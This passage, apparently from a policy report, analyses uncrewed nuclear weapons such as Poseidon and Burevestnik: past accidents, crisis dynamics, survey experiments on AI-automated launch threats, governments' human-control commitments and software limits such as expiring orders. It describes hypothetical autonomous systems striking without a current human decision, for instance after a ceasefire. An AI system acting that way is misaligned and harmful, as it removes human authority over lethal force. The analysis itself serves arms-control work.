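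Reese credits safety devices with preventing the weapons from arming at Palomares and at Goldsboro, North Carolina, where a B-52 broke up in 1961 and two bombs fell out. He does not name these devices in his account of Thule. Palomares and Goldsboro are good evidence against the fear that losing a nuclear vehicle means a nuclear explosion. Much of this should also apply to an uncrewed weapon, because protection built into the warhead works whether or not anyone is aboard. Russian warheads may have similar features, but public sources do not describe the safety features of Poseidon's or Burevestnik's warheads.

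Other safeguards depended on the crew. Reese lists switches on the aircraft that two people had to operate before a weapon could be armed or released, and others that blocked the arming signal until someone closed them by hand. On an uncrewed vehicle, a remote order and the software would have to replace these manual steps. The accidents are therefore good evidence that a crash need not set off the warhead, but much weaker evidence that faulty software would not arm it.

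The lack of a nuclear explosion in past accidents is also limited statistical evidence of safety. Reese's summary covers 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none occurred. Not all 32 are relevant, because in many of the early accidents the nuclear capsule was not in the weapon and a nuclear explosion was impossible. The National Security Archive also describes an official safety history in which some weapons in the B-52 crashes of the 1960s were "at risk of detonating". Confidence that an accident will not cause a nuclear explosion has to come mainly from how the devices work.

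Only some of the causes of the crashes would apply to uncrewed systems. The Palomares bomber collided with its refuelling tanker, and a reactor-powered vehicle would not need refuelling. But if such a vehicle crashed, it could scatter radioactive material from its reactor as well as its warhead.

### The missile recovered near Nyonoksa

The accident that most resembles the loss of a loitering weapon was an explosion on 8 August 2019 near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast. In *General Debate Statement*, a speech to a United Nations committee for the US State Department, DiNanno (2019) attributed it to a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He said the missile had been on the seabed, close to a large population, since a failed test early the previous year. Bugos (2019), in *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*, identifies the missile as Skyfall,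 the Western name for Burevestnik. Russia officially blamed an "isotope power source".

Accounts differ on what happened first. In a CNBC report cited by the Arms Control Association, a source familiar with the American intelligence assessment said that an explosion on one of the recovery vessels had caused a reaction in the missile's core. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Norsar suggested that there might have been two explosions. Hecla told NPR that the reactor might have restarted as the team hauled it up, and that this might have caused the blast. DiNanno's speech sharply attacked Russian policy, which is a reason for some caution, but the short-lived fission products that Russian monitors detected support the claim that a reactor was involved.

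If the American account is right, a reactor that had been on the seabed for about a year and a half was still dangerous enough to kill people who tried to retrieve it. An uncrewed system can still endanger people after a fault has ended its mission. A government that recalled a Poseidon or ordered it to sink would face the same problem.

The Nyonoksa accident is not evidence about wrongful use or intrusion. The missile was a prototype on a test, and nothing public shows that it carried a nuclear warhead. Russia presumably knew roughly where it was and could reach it from its own coast. If an armed vehicle were lost near a foreign port, that country might reach it first, and its recovery team might not know what kind of reactor it was lifting or whether the warhead was safe.

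## Why states might want such weapons, and what they do to a crisis

A loitering vehicle is hard to recall or even check on, so a government that builds one presumably expects substantial benefits from it.

### What the owner gains

The most obvious advantage of uncrewed aircraft is endurance. One of them, the Orion, has flown for 80 hours, while the longest B-2 bomber missions have lasted 40. The comparison is imperfect because the Orion is much lighter. Horowitz and colleagues also cite a 64-day record for an aircraft refueled in flight, which two men set in a small Cessna in the late 1950s. People can therefore stay in the air for weeks, but after that long they might not be fit to judge a nuclear order.

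A longer flight also helps a weapon survive, because an enemy can destroy a bomber much more easily on its runway than in the air. A vehicle that stays out for months spends less time at its base. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that this protection could matter most to countries with few nuclear weapons.

Leaders who expect some of their weapons to survive can wait to see whether an attack is real. Crewed submarines already give the United States and Russia this extra time, so gaining that time matters more to a country without a reliable submarine force.

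Long flights could also help leaders signal in a crisis. A leader could keep a nuclear-armed drone in view of an opponent for days, then bring it home as a concession. Horowitz and colleagues add that drones might be a cheaper alternative to bombers for less powerful states, though cheap aircraft would be easier to shoot down.

The case for such weapons is strongest for a recoverable autonomous aircraft, which no country is known to have armed with nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon torpedo and Burevestnik cruise missile might survive a first strike, but they are poorly suited to signalling because they are not meant to return after launch.

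### Why an insecure state might accept more risk

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues argue that countries unsure they have one will accept riskier kinds of automation. A country that trusts its submarines to survive an attack would gain little from a machine that reacts faster or waits longer, and would still risk an accident. If a country fears losing its leaders or its whole arsenal in one attack, it may see an occasional malfunction as the lesser danger. It might then automate its early warning, send out uncrewed weapons, let them choose targets, or even automate the launch.

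Some of their evidence concerns early warning. According to research they cite, Chinese officials worry most about failing to detect a real attack, while American officials worry more about false alarms. China has invested heavily in software that would help its forces identify an attack quickly. This evidence fits the argument but doesn't show that China would put a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle.

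In his 2026 article, Horowitz considers what might make more countries feel insecure. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines, and drones could follow mobile missile launchers. He doubts that this would let anyone destroy an entire force, because the launchers would move while the attacker was relaying their positions, and tracking submarines across the oceans would take a huge number of sensors. Even so, a government might act on the fear of losing its force.

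Autocrats have another reason to want such weapons, because they often distrust their own soldiers, who might disobey an order to fire. Horowitz thinks this distrust could eventually outweigh autocrats' reluctance to hand power to machines.

He also thinks people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and later about as much as it deserves. If he is right, the most dangerous combination would be a frightened government and a new technology, because the government would want the weapon to work and would not yet know how it fails.

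But Horowitz also thinks most countries are unlikely to build uncrewed nuclear systems if they expect to lose control of them, because leaders like to keep control over escalation and armed forces want weapons that work. He acknowledges that Russia is a large exception. Russia is the main country building these weapons, so his argument doesn't apply to most of the work on them.

Russia is also a difficult case for the insecurity argument, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Putin has presented Poseidon as a response to American missile defences. Russian leaders fear that the United States could combine these defences with precise conventional weapons to neutralize their deterrent. The argument depends on what leaders believe, so Russia can still fit it. But if the main evidence of a government's insecurity is that it builds risky weapons, insecurity does little to explain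 why it builds them. A better test would be whether more vulnerable nuclear powers automate more than secure ones. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might be tempted to automate, and accepts that the evidence to settle the question doesn't exist yet.

### A vehicle near a naval base

The weapon looks very different to the country it threatens. Horowitz writes that Poseidon could in theory wait near the American coast for years. Nobody has publicly shown that it can, but suppose that a similar vehicle is waiting there.

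Two nuclear powers are in a crisis but have not started fighting. The defender's navy detects a large uncrewed vehicle, motionless, 40 kilometres from a base for its missile submarines. The vehicle is outside the defender's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. At 70 knots it could reach the base in about 18 minutes, less than a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States. Because the vehicle can wait, its owner's leaders have more time to decide, but its position so close to the base leaves the defender less time.

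The defender doesn't know whether the vehicle carries a nuclear warhead or what its orders are. Sonar can give its position and rough size, but not its instructions. Its launch need not mean that an attack is coming, because it may still need a release order. However, it may already have received one, or it may be programmed to strike if attacked. The owner may have put it there to guarantee retaliation, but from there it could also destroy the defender's submarines in port in a surprise attack.

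Tracking the vehicle is the most cautious choice. It buys time, and the defender may learn something from how the vehicle behaves. But if the owner finds out, it may conclude that the defender is preparing to destroy the vehicle, and feel pressure to use it first. The pursuit could also trigger the vehicle's evasion program. A vehicle that accelerates to escape a destroyer might look exactly like one that has begun its attack, especially if its escape route passes near the base. Meanwhile, the defender would want to get its submarines out of port, which the owner could take for preparations to strike.

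If the defender keeps its tracking secret, the owner may assume that nobody has found the vehicle, or that the defender has decided to tolerate it, and send more.

The defender could instead warn the owner privately and demand that it withdraw the vehicle within, say, six hours. This gives the owner a chance to explain or back down. But if the vehicle listens for orders only every eight hours, the owner might agree at once and still miss the deadline. The defender would see that the vehicle had not moved and could reasonably take this as a refusal. Even if the owner said it had sent a recall, both sides might be unable to confirm that it had worked. A warning also reveals that the defender can find these vehicles, so the owner may fear for the others it has hidden. A public warning would be worse, because the owner's leaders would have to back down in front of everyone.

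A defender that destroys the vehicle removes the immediate threat, and may regard the attack as a limited act of self-defence that kills nobody. But the owner may see it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, particularly if it had counted on the vehicle for retaliation. If the vehicle stops reporting, the owner may not know whether it broke down or the defender sank it, or whether the defender is hunting the rest.

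A simple calculation shows how much the decision depends on things the defender can't know. Let p be the chance that the vehicle will strike if the defender leaves it alone. Let f be the chance that an attack fails to stop such a strike, and r the chance that the attack provokes a nuclear strike that would not otherwise have happened. If these risks are independent, the chance of a nuclear strike after an attack is r + fp(1 − r). Attacking therefore lowers the danger only if

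p > r / [1 − f(1 − r)]

The table gives the smallest value of p that would justify an attack, for some invented values of f and r.

| | 5% chance that the attack provokes a nuclear strike | 20% chance that the attack provokes a nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance that the attack fails | 6% | 24% |
| 50% chance that the attack fails | 10% | 33% |

Two advisers could agree that the vehicle has a 15% chance of striking and still disagree about attacking it, because they expect different reactions from its owner. The calculation also counts every nuclear strike as equally bad. If the owner might respond with hundreds of warheads, the defender should require stronger evidence before attacking a vehicle that carries one.

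The defender has the best chance of destroying the vehicle while it lies still, but this is also when the defender knows least about what it will do. Once the vehicle starts moving towards the base, the defender knows much more about its orders but has only minutes to hit a fast target.

Leaders in this position will probably fall back on what they already believe about their opponent. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that was supposed to predict when the Soviet Union would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. In 1983 the Soviet Union allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack. A government might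 well misread a silent nuclear weapon outside one of its submarine bases in the same way.

### Signals that nobody sees, and signals that invite attack

The owner could avoid this confrontation by hiding the vehicle well, but a hidden vehicle sends no signal. Hiding it need not weaken general deterrence. Missile submarines deter attacks even though their locations are secret, because their owners have made it known that some are always at sea. But leaders who want to show resolve in a particular crisis gain nothing by sending out another vehicle that the opponent doesn't notice. If the opponent finds it later, the secrecy will make the deployment look like preparation for a surprise attack.

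The owner could announce the deployment or let the opponent see it. That sends a clear signal, but the opponent then knows where to look. The opponent may also be more willing to attack an uncrewed vehicle than a bomber or submarine, because nobody would die in the attack. The owner might respond by making the vehicle more dangerous to attack, for instance by declaring that it will strike if attacked. The opponent couldn't check whether this was true.

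Even signals that an opponent can see may achieve little. In October 1969 President Nixon ordered American nuclear forces onto higher alert for about two and a half weeks. He hoped that Soviet leaders would notice, fear that he might escalate the war in Vietnam, and press North Vietnam to accept a settlement. Near the end of the alert, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north, although Strategic Air Command had ended its regular airborne alert the year before. The government did not announce the alert publicly and kept its purpose from most of the commanders who carried it out.

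Soviet intelligence apparently noticed at least part of the alert. But there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders put new pressure on North Vietnam because of it, and American forces went on fighting in Vietnam for more than three years. The alert may have failed partly because its purpose was unclear. The Soviet Union had come close to war with China that year, so Soviet leaders could have thought the alert was about China. This failure is some evidence that nuclear signalling is unreliable, though it doesn't prove that it never works.

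The bombers could at least land when Nixon ended the alert, which one-way vehicles could not have done.

### Whether automated threats work

A government might want its opponent to worry about what a weapon will do by itself. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to make convincing, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. The usual comparison is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out his steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Automating a nuclear attack might have a similar effect, since software will follow its instructions even when the result is suicidal.

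Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with survey experiments in Britain, reported in *Out of the Loop* (2025) and in a journal article, *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In the Estonia scenario described earlier, which is set in 2030, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Humans control the launch in one version and artificial intelligence controls it in the other. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

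Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one sample of members of parliament. The table shows how people's answers differed when the threat was automated rather than under human control.

| Sample | Versions each person read | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Belief that Russia might launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
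| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | One | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | One | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | Both, in random order | No significant difference, about 39% for each | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

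The first public survey said outright that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include some way to override the computer. The effect on belief still appeared in the later surveys, which makes it the most solid result. Their August 2026 article puts the effect at over 13 points, a figure that probably comes from the second public sample.

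The 2025 paper also compared both nuclear threats with a vaguer warning. Only 35% of the first sample thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56% when Putin made an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. An explicit nuclear threat therefore had a substantial effect even without automation. It also partly backfired by making people more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

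Members of parliament were less willing to defy an automated threat even though they didn't find it more believable, which is the hardest result to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, an unprecedented automated threat might have given them a better excuse to back down in front of voters. The survey didn't test either explanation. The result could also be due to chance. The reported p-value is about 0.02, meaning that if automation had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time. The chance of at least one such result among the table's three outcomes would then be about 6%, if the outcomes are treated as independent.

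Answers to a survey are also weak evidence of what leaders would do in a crisis. The respondents risked nothing, and they had no intelligence briefings or arguments with allies to change their minds. Most members of parliament would not take part in the real decision. Most importantly, the respondents all knew that the automation was real. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem of proving this in a crisis to tearing out a car's steering wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window. The owner loses control of the weapon, but the opponent doesn't know this.

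The experiments concerned a national launch system, so they are even weaker evidence about a loitering vehicle. A defender who finds such a vehicle can follow it or try to sink it, and the survey didn't include those options.

The August article discusses how a government could bluff by claiming to have automated its weapons, hoping to frighten its opponents without risking an accident. The government would be very unlikely to prove the claim by sharing the software, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a country losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his army. They argue that even a moderate chance that the claim is true might make an opponent consider backing down.

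That seems right, but the same uncertainty could make the opponent more aggressive. A defender who half believed that the vehicle near its base would attack automatically might sink it before anything could trigger an attack. The survey measured willingness to defend Estonia, so it can't show how often a threat would have this effect.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the 9 to 13 point effects "meaningful but modest". They recommend that governments threaten sanctions in advance against any country that automates nuclear launch, and that NATO rehearse its response to a threat from such a country. They also want nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike capabilities, because a state that doesn't fear losing its leaders and weapons in a surprise attack has less reason to automate.

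### Whether the nuclear balance changes

There is a fairly strong case that these weapons add little to deterrence, which makes many of these dangers harder to accept. Russia already has well over a thousand nuclear warheads on missiles and bombers, while the submarines Belgorod and Khabarovsk could reportedly carry ten Poseidons together. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that Poseidon would improve Russia's deterrent only marginally, because it can't reach command centres, missile silos or cities far from the coast.

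Poseidon seems to add little to Russia's ability to deter an attack, because Russia can already destroy New York and Los Angeles with missiles. Poseidon's inability to hit inland targets is a weaker reason to think so. Russia only has to threaten damage that the United States would find unacceptable, and destroying those two cities would surely qualify.

Russia would presumably argue that American missile defences might improve. If they could stop most ballistic missiles, a weapon that travels under water would be valuable insurance, and a cruise missile that could fly around the defences might be too. No existing defence can stop most of an arsenal as large as Russia's, and Russia could also respond to a better one by building more missiles or decoys. Burevestnik, the cruise missile, is the weaker insurance because it is slow and has to survive hours of flight while its own reactor damages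 it.

The judgement might also differ for other countries. Horowitz and colleagues note that a nuclear torpedo would matter more against an opponent whose important targets are mostly near the sea. A small nuclear power facing such an opponent could gain a great deal from a few vehicles that reliably survived a first strike.

Poseidon might also change a war at sea, even if it hardly affects an all-out nuclear exchange. If Russian leaders thought it could reliably destroy an aircraft carrier group, they might be more willing to use a nuclear weapon far from any city. Horowitz and colleagues think this could frighten Western governments into restraint, or lead them to promise a nuclear response. A limited attack on land would be much less plausible with a very large warhead, because the victim would be unlikely to see it as limited.

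So the claim that the balance is unchanged seems right for now, if it means that Russia and the United States can each still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. But the incident near the naval base could still start a war between two countries whose ability to retaliate was never in doubt. The less Poseidon and Burevestnik add to Russia's deterrent, the harder it is to justify even a small increase in the risk of such a war.

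## Rules and design limits that would keep the decision with people

All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have publicly accepted some form of human control over their nuclear weapons. But they rarely say when a person must decide, which matters a great deal for a weapon that can wait near its target.

A hypothetical case helps test their wording. Suppose a leader approves the launch of an uncrewed vehicle and names the port it should destroy, but lets its software choose when to strike within the next ten days. The leader has decided to use a nuclear weapon but not when to use it. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire on the sixth day, the vehicle might still strike on the eighth.

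### What governments have promised

The table applies this test to the main official texts, most of which appear in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The verdicts are interpretations because no government has publicly answered the question.

| Commitment | Status in late 2026 | Would it stop a machine from choosing when to strike? |
|---|---|---|
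| Joint American, British and French paper, 2022 | France cited it again in 2026 | Probably, if choosing the time is a "critical" action |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | No public withdrawal | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | No public withdrawal | Probably not |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | Law | Only if AI chooses the time and "execution" includes the strike itself |
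| Chinese arms control white paper, November 2025 | Current policy | Probably not |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Current policy | Unclear |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Current policy | Probably not |

The joint paper of 2022 has the most useful wording. The three governments promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Choosing the day of a strike looks like one of those actions. A government could reply that timing is a technical detail, like the moment when a missile's computer releases its warhead, but that reply seems weak here because the choice of day determines whether the warhead explodes before or after the ceasefire.

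Biden and Xi affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leader in the test case could say he made that decision when he ordered the launch. After Xi met President Trump in September 2026, the Chinese government affirmed in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). That phrase covers more technology but is even vaguer about who has to do what.

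The Trump administration has kept the American promise, with a small change. In May 2026 it said it would retain a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. It dropped the 2022 phrase about "all actions critical to" those decisions, which makes the new text less explicit about the steps in between.

A lot therefore depends on what "in the loop" means. The Pentagon's 2012 definition is not reassuring, because it doesn't cover the time of the attack. It requires only that a human operator select specific targets and authorize attacks on them, and the leader in the test case has done both. A person who can only step in to stop the weapon is "on the loop", and a vehicle that nobody can contact doesn't meet even that lower standard.

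The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which also deals with lost communications. Its 2012 text bars an uncrewed platform that loses contact from choosing new targets, but not from attacking a target that an authorized operator has already selected. That seems reasonable for a conventional missile, but for a nuclear weapon that has been waiting off a port for a month, it would leave out the most important safeguard, a human decision at the time of the attack. American officials haven't said whether they apply the directive's definition to the nuclear promise.

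Congress came closer to addressing this in section 1638, which sets a policy that AI must not weaken the need for "positive human actions in execution of decisions" that the President makes about nuclear use. If "execution" includes the strike itself, someone has to act near the time of the strike, but if it means only the launch, the President's original order is enough. The section also covers only AI, so it does not apply to a simple timer.

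Britain has the strictest wording. It promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times", which a vehicle out of contact would seem to violate. But British missile submarines also patrol without two-way communication with London, and they carry sealed instructions in case the government is destroyed. Britain must therefore consider a crew following standing orders to be under political control. Another government could try the same argument for software, although software can't question its orders.

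China wants all relevant weapons "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions", a purpose that doesn't cover the strike in the test case, which was authorized. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), about 60 of the 100 countries at a 2024 meeting in Seoul endorsed an agreement that repeats the broader wording about "all actions", but China did not.

Russia has joined none of the Western or American–Chinese statements, but it said in its 2026 report that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by the highest leadership (unofficial machine translation). A leader who approves a launch has arguably played that role, whatever the machine does later. Russia told the United Nations in a December 2024 comment that human control is an important constraint on weapons with AI. But it opposed putting terms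 such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states have not yet specified which actions must stay under human oversight. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of human control, so that they can't use the same language to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Without an agreed definition, Russia can decide for itself what human control means for Poseidon.

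International meetings in 2025 and 2026 did not produce a binding rule. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The NPT conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Perry World House adds that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

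Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration. Its only point about nuclear weapons is a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the full text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI, human control or uncrewed weapons. Putin said afterwards that it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

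### What New START covered, and what is left

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Even while it was in force, Russia could have deployed Poseidon and Burevestnik without breaking the treaty's limits.

The treaty capped land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. It defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path, like a thrown ball, for most of its flight. That definition excluded Poseidon, which is launched from a submarine but travels under power through water, and Burevestnik, which flies under power. The treaty covered long-range cruise missiles only through the bombers that carry them, so it did not cover the ground-launched Burevestnik.

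The one possible way to bring them in was Article V, which let either side raise the matter in the two countries' commission for running the treaty if it thought a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging. The United States therefore had a right to discuss Poseidon, but any new limit would have needed Russia's consent. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, three years before the treaty ended.

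New START probably would have limited uncrewed nuclear bombers, because it defined heavy bombers by their range and weapons, not by whether they had a crew. Nobody has publicly built such a bomber, and the treaty would not have covered the two uncrewed nuclear weapons that Russia has tested.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) points out that the United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War risk-reduction measures. Under one of them, they notify each other before launching certain missiles. But that agreement covers only ballistic missiles, so Russia does not have to announce when a submarine launches a Poseidon.

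The Seabed Treaty, which took effect in 1972, forbids countries to place nuclear weapons, or launchers designed for them, on the sea floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. A country may place them within 12 miles of its own coast. Russia would therefore break the treaty by installing a Poseidon launcher on the floor of the mid-Atlantic, but not by installing one close to its own shore.

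It is less clear whether the Seabed Treaty bans a Poseidon that lies on the bottom without a launcher. When the United States joined the treaty, its officials considered a submersible that can navigate above the seabed to be like any other ship, even while it rests on the bottom. Under that reading, Russia could legally leave an armed Poseidon on the seabed just outside another country's territorial waters, which would be one of the most dangerous ways to use it.

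A future treaty could count these weapons fairly easily, but a cap on their number would not control where they wait. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China might voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia's two carriers could reportedly hold ten Poseidons, which would take up 1.4% of that limit. A country could stay well under the cap and still keep a Poseidon off a naval base, where even one could start the kind of crisis described earlier.

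### Limits that another country could partly check

Rules about where the weapon is, and who is with it, are easier to check than rules about what its software does.

The simplest rule is to ban armed patrols without a crew. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for this rule for bombers in *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016). It would prevent more failures than any other rule, because there would be no uncrewed weapon to recall, hack or lose. Patrols would be shorter, since crews get tired. A country with safe missile submarines would give up little, but a country without them would lose a fairly cheap way to keep weapons away from vulnerable bases.

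Checking compliance would be difficult for aircraft that can fly with or without a crew, as the US Air Force has said the B-21 can. Satellite images can't show whether there is a pilot in the cockpit or a nuclear weapon in the bomb bay. Inspectors could examine the aircraft on the ground, as they did with bombers under New START, but they wouldn't be there for every take-off.

A less demanding rule would keep each weapon on its crewed carrier until leaders decide to strike. Russia could keep Poseidon, but launching it would mean ordering an attack, as launching a missile does. No armed vehicle would be left waiting at sea when a crisis ended. A long journey could still take days, so Russian leaders would want a way to recall the weapon.

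This would add little risk for Russia while the carriers are at sea, because a submerged submarine is already hard to find. The risk would be greater in port, where an attacker could destroy up to ten weapons by hitting two submarines. Other countries could partly verify compliance. Satellites can show when a carrier is at its pier, and a submarine following it might hear a vehicle of around 100 tonnes leave its tube, but nobody could prove that every launch had been detected. Russia may well plan to operate this way already, since the experts in Izvestia seemed to be describing ordinary submarine patrols.

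Governments could also agree to keep armed uncrewed vehicles away from each other's coasts. In a study of confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems, CNAS (2024) asked whether countries should restrict or prohibit them in particular areas. The main benefit is the time a weapon would need to reach the coast from the edge of such a zone, which the table shows for Poseidon at 70 knots and Burevestnik at 930 km/h.

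| Distance from the coast | Poseidon | Burevestnik |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 500 km | 4 hours | 32 minutes |
| 1,000 km | 8 hours | 65 minutes |
| 2,000 km | 15 hours | 2 hours |

A 1,000-kilometre zone would give the defender about eight hours against Poseidon if it detected the vehicle at the boundary. The zone would help much less against Burevestnik. Waiting outside it would reduce the weapon's survivability only slightly, because a vehicle in mid-ocean is further from the defender's sensors and jammers. The vehicle may also be closer to its owner's transmitters. But its final run would be longer, which would give the defender more time to intercept it.

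This is also the easiest limit to check, because the defender can use its own sonar and does not need to know the vehicle's orders. A vehicle inside the zone breaks the agreement whatever its software would do next. That would remove some of the guesswork from the crisis near the naval base, but the defender would still have to decide whether to attack.

Sonar can't tell whether a vehicle carries a warhead or survey equipment, however, so the zone would probably have to exclude every large uncrewed vehicle, armed or not. Navies that want such vehicles for surveillance or laying mines would object. The zone's width would also have to vary from place to place, because a 1,000-kilometre zone off northern Norway would take in Russia's own submarine bases on the Kola peninsula. States would have to negotiate every exception.

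### Limits inside the weapon

Requiring a fresh, authenticated order after launch directly addresses the test case, because neither a clock nor a sensor can then trigger the strike on its own. If the message is lost, there is no strike, but that seems a modest drawback for a country that also has crewed submarines.

An expiry time on the order prevents a different failure, in which a genuine order reaches the vehicle after leaders have changed their minds. The cost depends on how often the vehicle listens. Suppose that leaders send an order valid for V hours, and the enemy then destroys their headquarters while surviving transmitters keep repeating the message. If the vehicle listens every L hours, and the order goes out at a random point between two listening times, then

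chance that the vehicle hears the order before it expires = V/L, if V is less than L

If an order expires after six hours, a vehicle that listens every eight hours has a 75% chance of hearing it in time, while one that listens every three days has about an 8% chance. If the leaders survive, they can send another order, so expiry is a minor drawback in most situations. It becomes a serious one after an attack that kills the leaders, which is the situation a second-strike weapon is meant for.

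The builders also have to decide whether an order's time limit applies to when the vehicle receives it or to when the weapon detonates. If a six-hour limit applies only to receipt, a vehicle could accept the order in the last minute, travel for four hours and strike about ten hours after the decision. A limit on detonation would be tighter.

Disabling the warhead after a loss of contact prevents the vehicle from striking because it has stopped receiving messages, and makes a lost vehicle safer for anyone who finds it. It also reduces survivability the most, because an enemy could disarm the weapon by jamming it. A grace period reduces that risk. For example, a healthy vehicle might listen once a day, miss 1% of messages independently of one another, and disable its warhead after three misses in a row. Harmless misses would then have only about a 1 in 5,700 chance of disabling the warhead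 during a 180-day patrol. An enemy would have to jam the vehicle for three days, possibly without having found it. A longer grace period would make jamming harder still, but would leave a live warhead out of contact for longer.

A vehicle with a permanently broken receiver would also disable itself after three days. That seems right, since nobody could recall it.

Another country could not directly verify any of these three rules, because they exist only in software. An owner who let inspectors read the program would risk showing them how to defeat it, and could load a different version after they left. The owner could give inspectors a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, to compare with the software on each vehicle before it sailed. A match would show that the program had not changed but not what it does, and the inspectors would need to trust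 the device that calculated the fingerprint. No nuclear power has publicly offered anything like this.

The effects of these rules would also depend on whether the owner makes them public. An owner has good reason to tell an opponent that its weapons need a fresh order, because the opponent then has less to fear from a vehicle it finds. But if the owner announces that a weapon disables itself when it loses contact, the opponent learns that it can disable the weapon by jamming its communications.

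A rule can be worth adopting even if other countries can't verify it. A country would also suffer if its own weapon destroyed a port after a ceasefire, so it has a strong interest in getting the software right. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). Audits by a country's own engineers wouldn't reassure an enemy, but they might catch a mistake in how the vehicle handles an expired order. Kimball also wants the nuclear powers to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

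### A ban on nuclear warheads aboard uncrewed platforms

In April 2026 an article in The Diplomat, a magazine about Asian affairs, proposed that the United States and China ban nuclear warheads aboard uncrewed platforms. Neither country has publicly deployed such a weapon, so they would be giving up an option rather than an existing force. Perry World House argues that an agreement reached now would stay useful for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly.

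The most serious problem is the definition. Ballistic missiles have no crew, so a ban on nuclear warheads aboard anything uncrewed would outlaw most of both arsenals. Limiting the ban to uncrewed launch platforms would make it acceptable, because missiles count as delivery vehicles and would still be allowed. That version would prohibit a nuclear-armed drone bomber, but it would exempt Poseidon and Burevestnik, the weapons that most need a ban, because they are not meant to return and so also count as delivery vehicles.

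Defining the banned weapon by time might work better. For example, the countries could prohibit any nuclear weapon that can detonate more than six hours after a person last ordered the strike. A ballistic missile that flies for half an hour would comply, and so would a cruise missile released by a bomber 2,500 kilometres from its target, which at 800 km/h needs about three hours. A Poseidon crossing an ocean would not comply unless it needed another order within about 780 kilometres of its target. This limit would separate the weapons in roughly the right way, but it is again a rule about software, so compliance would be just as hard to check.

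A proposal published in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, would ban nuclear systems that can fire independently after a human has locked in the target, which is almost exactly the test case. It also favours an agreement led by the five NPT nuclear powers, including Russia.

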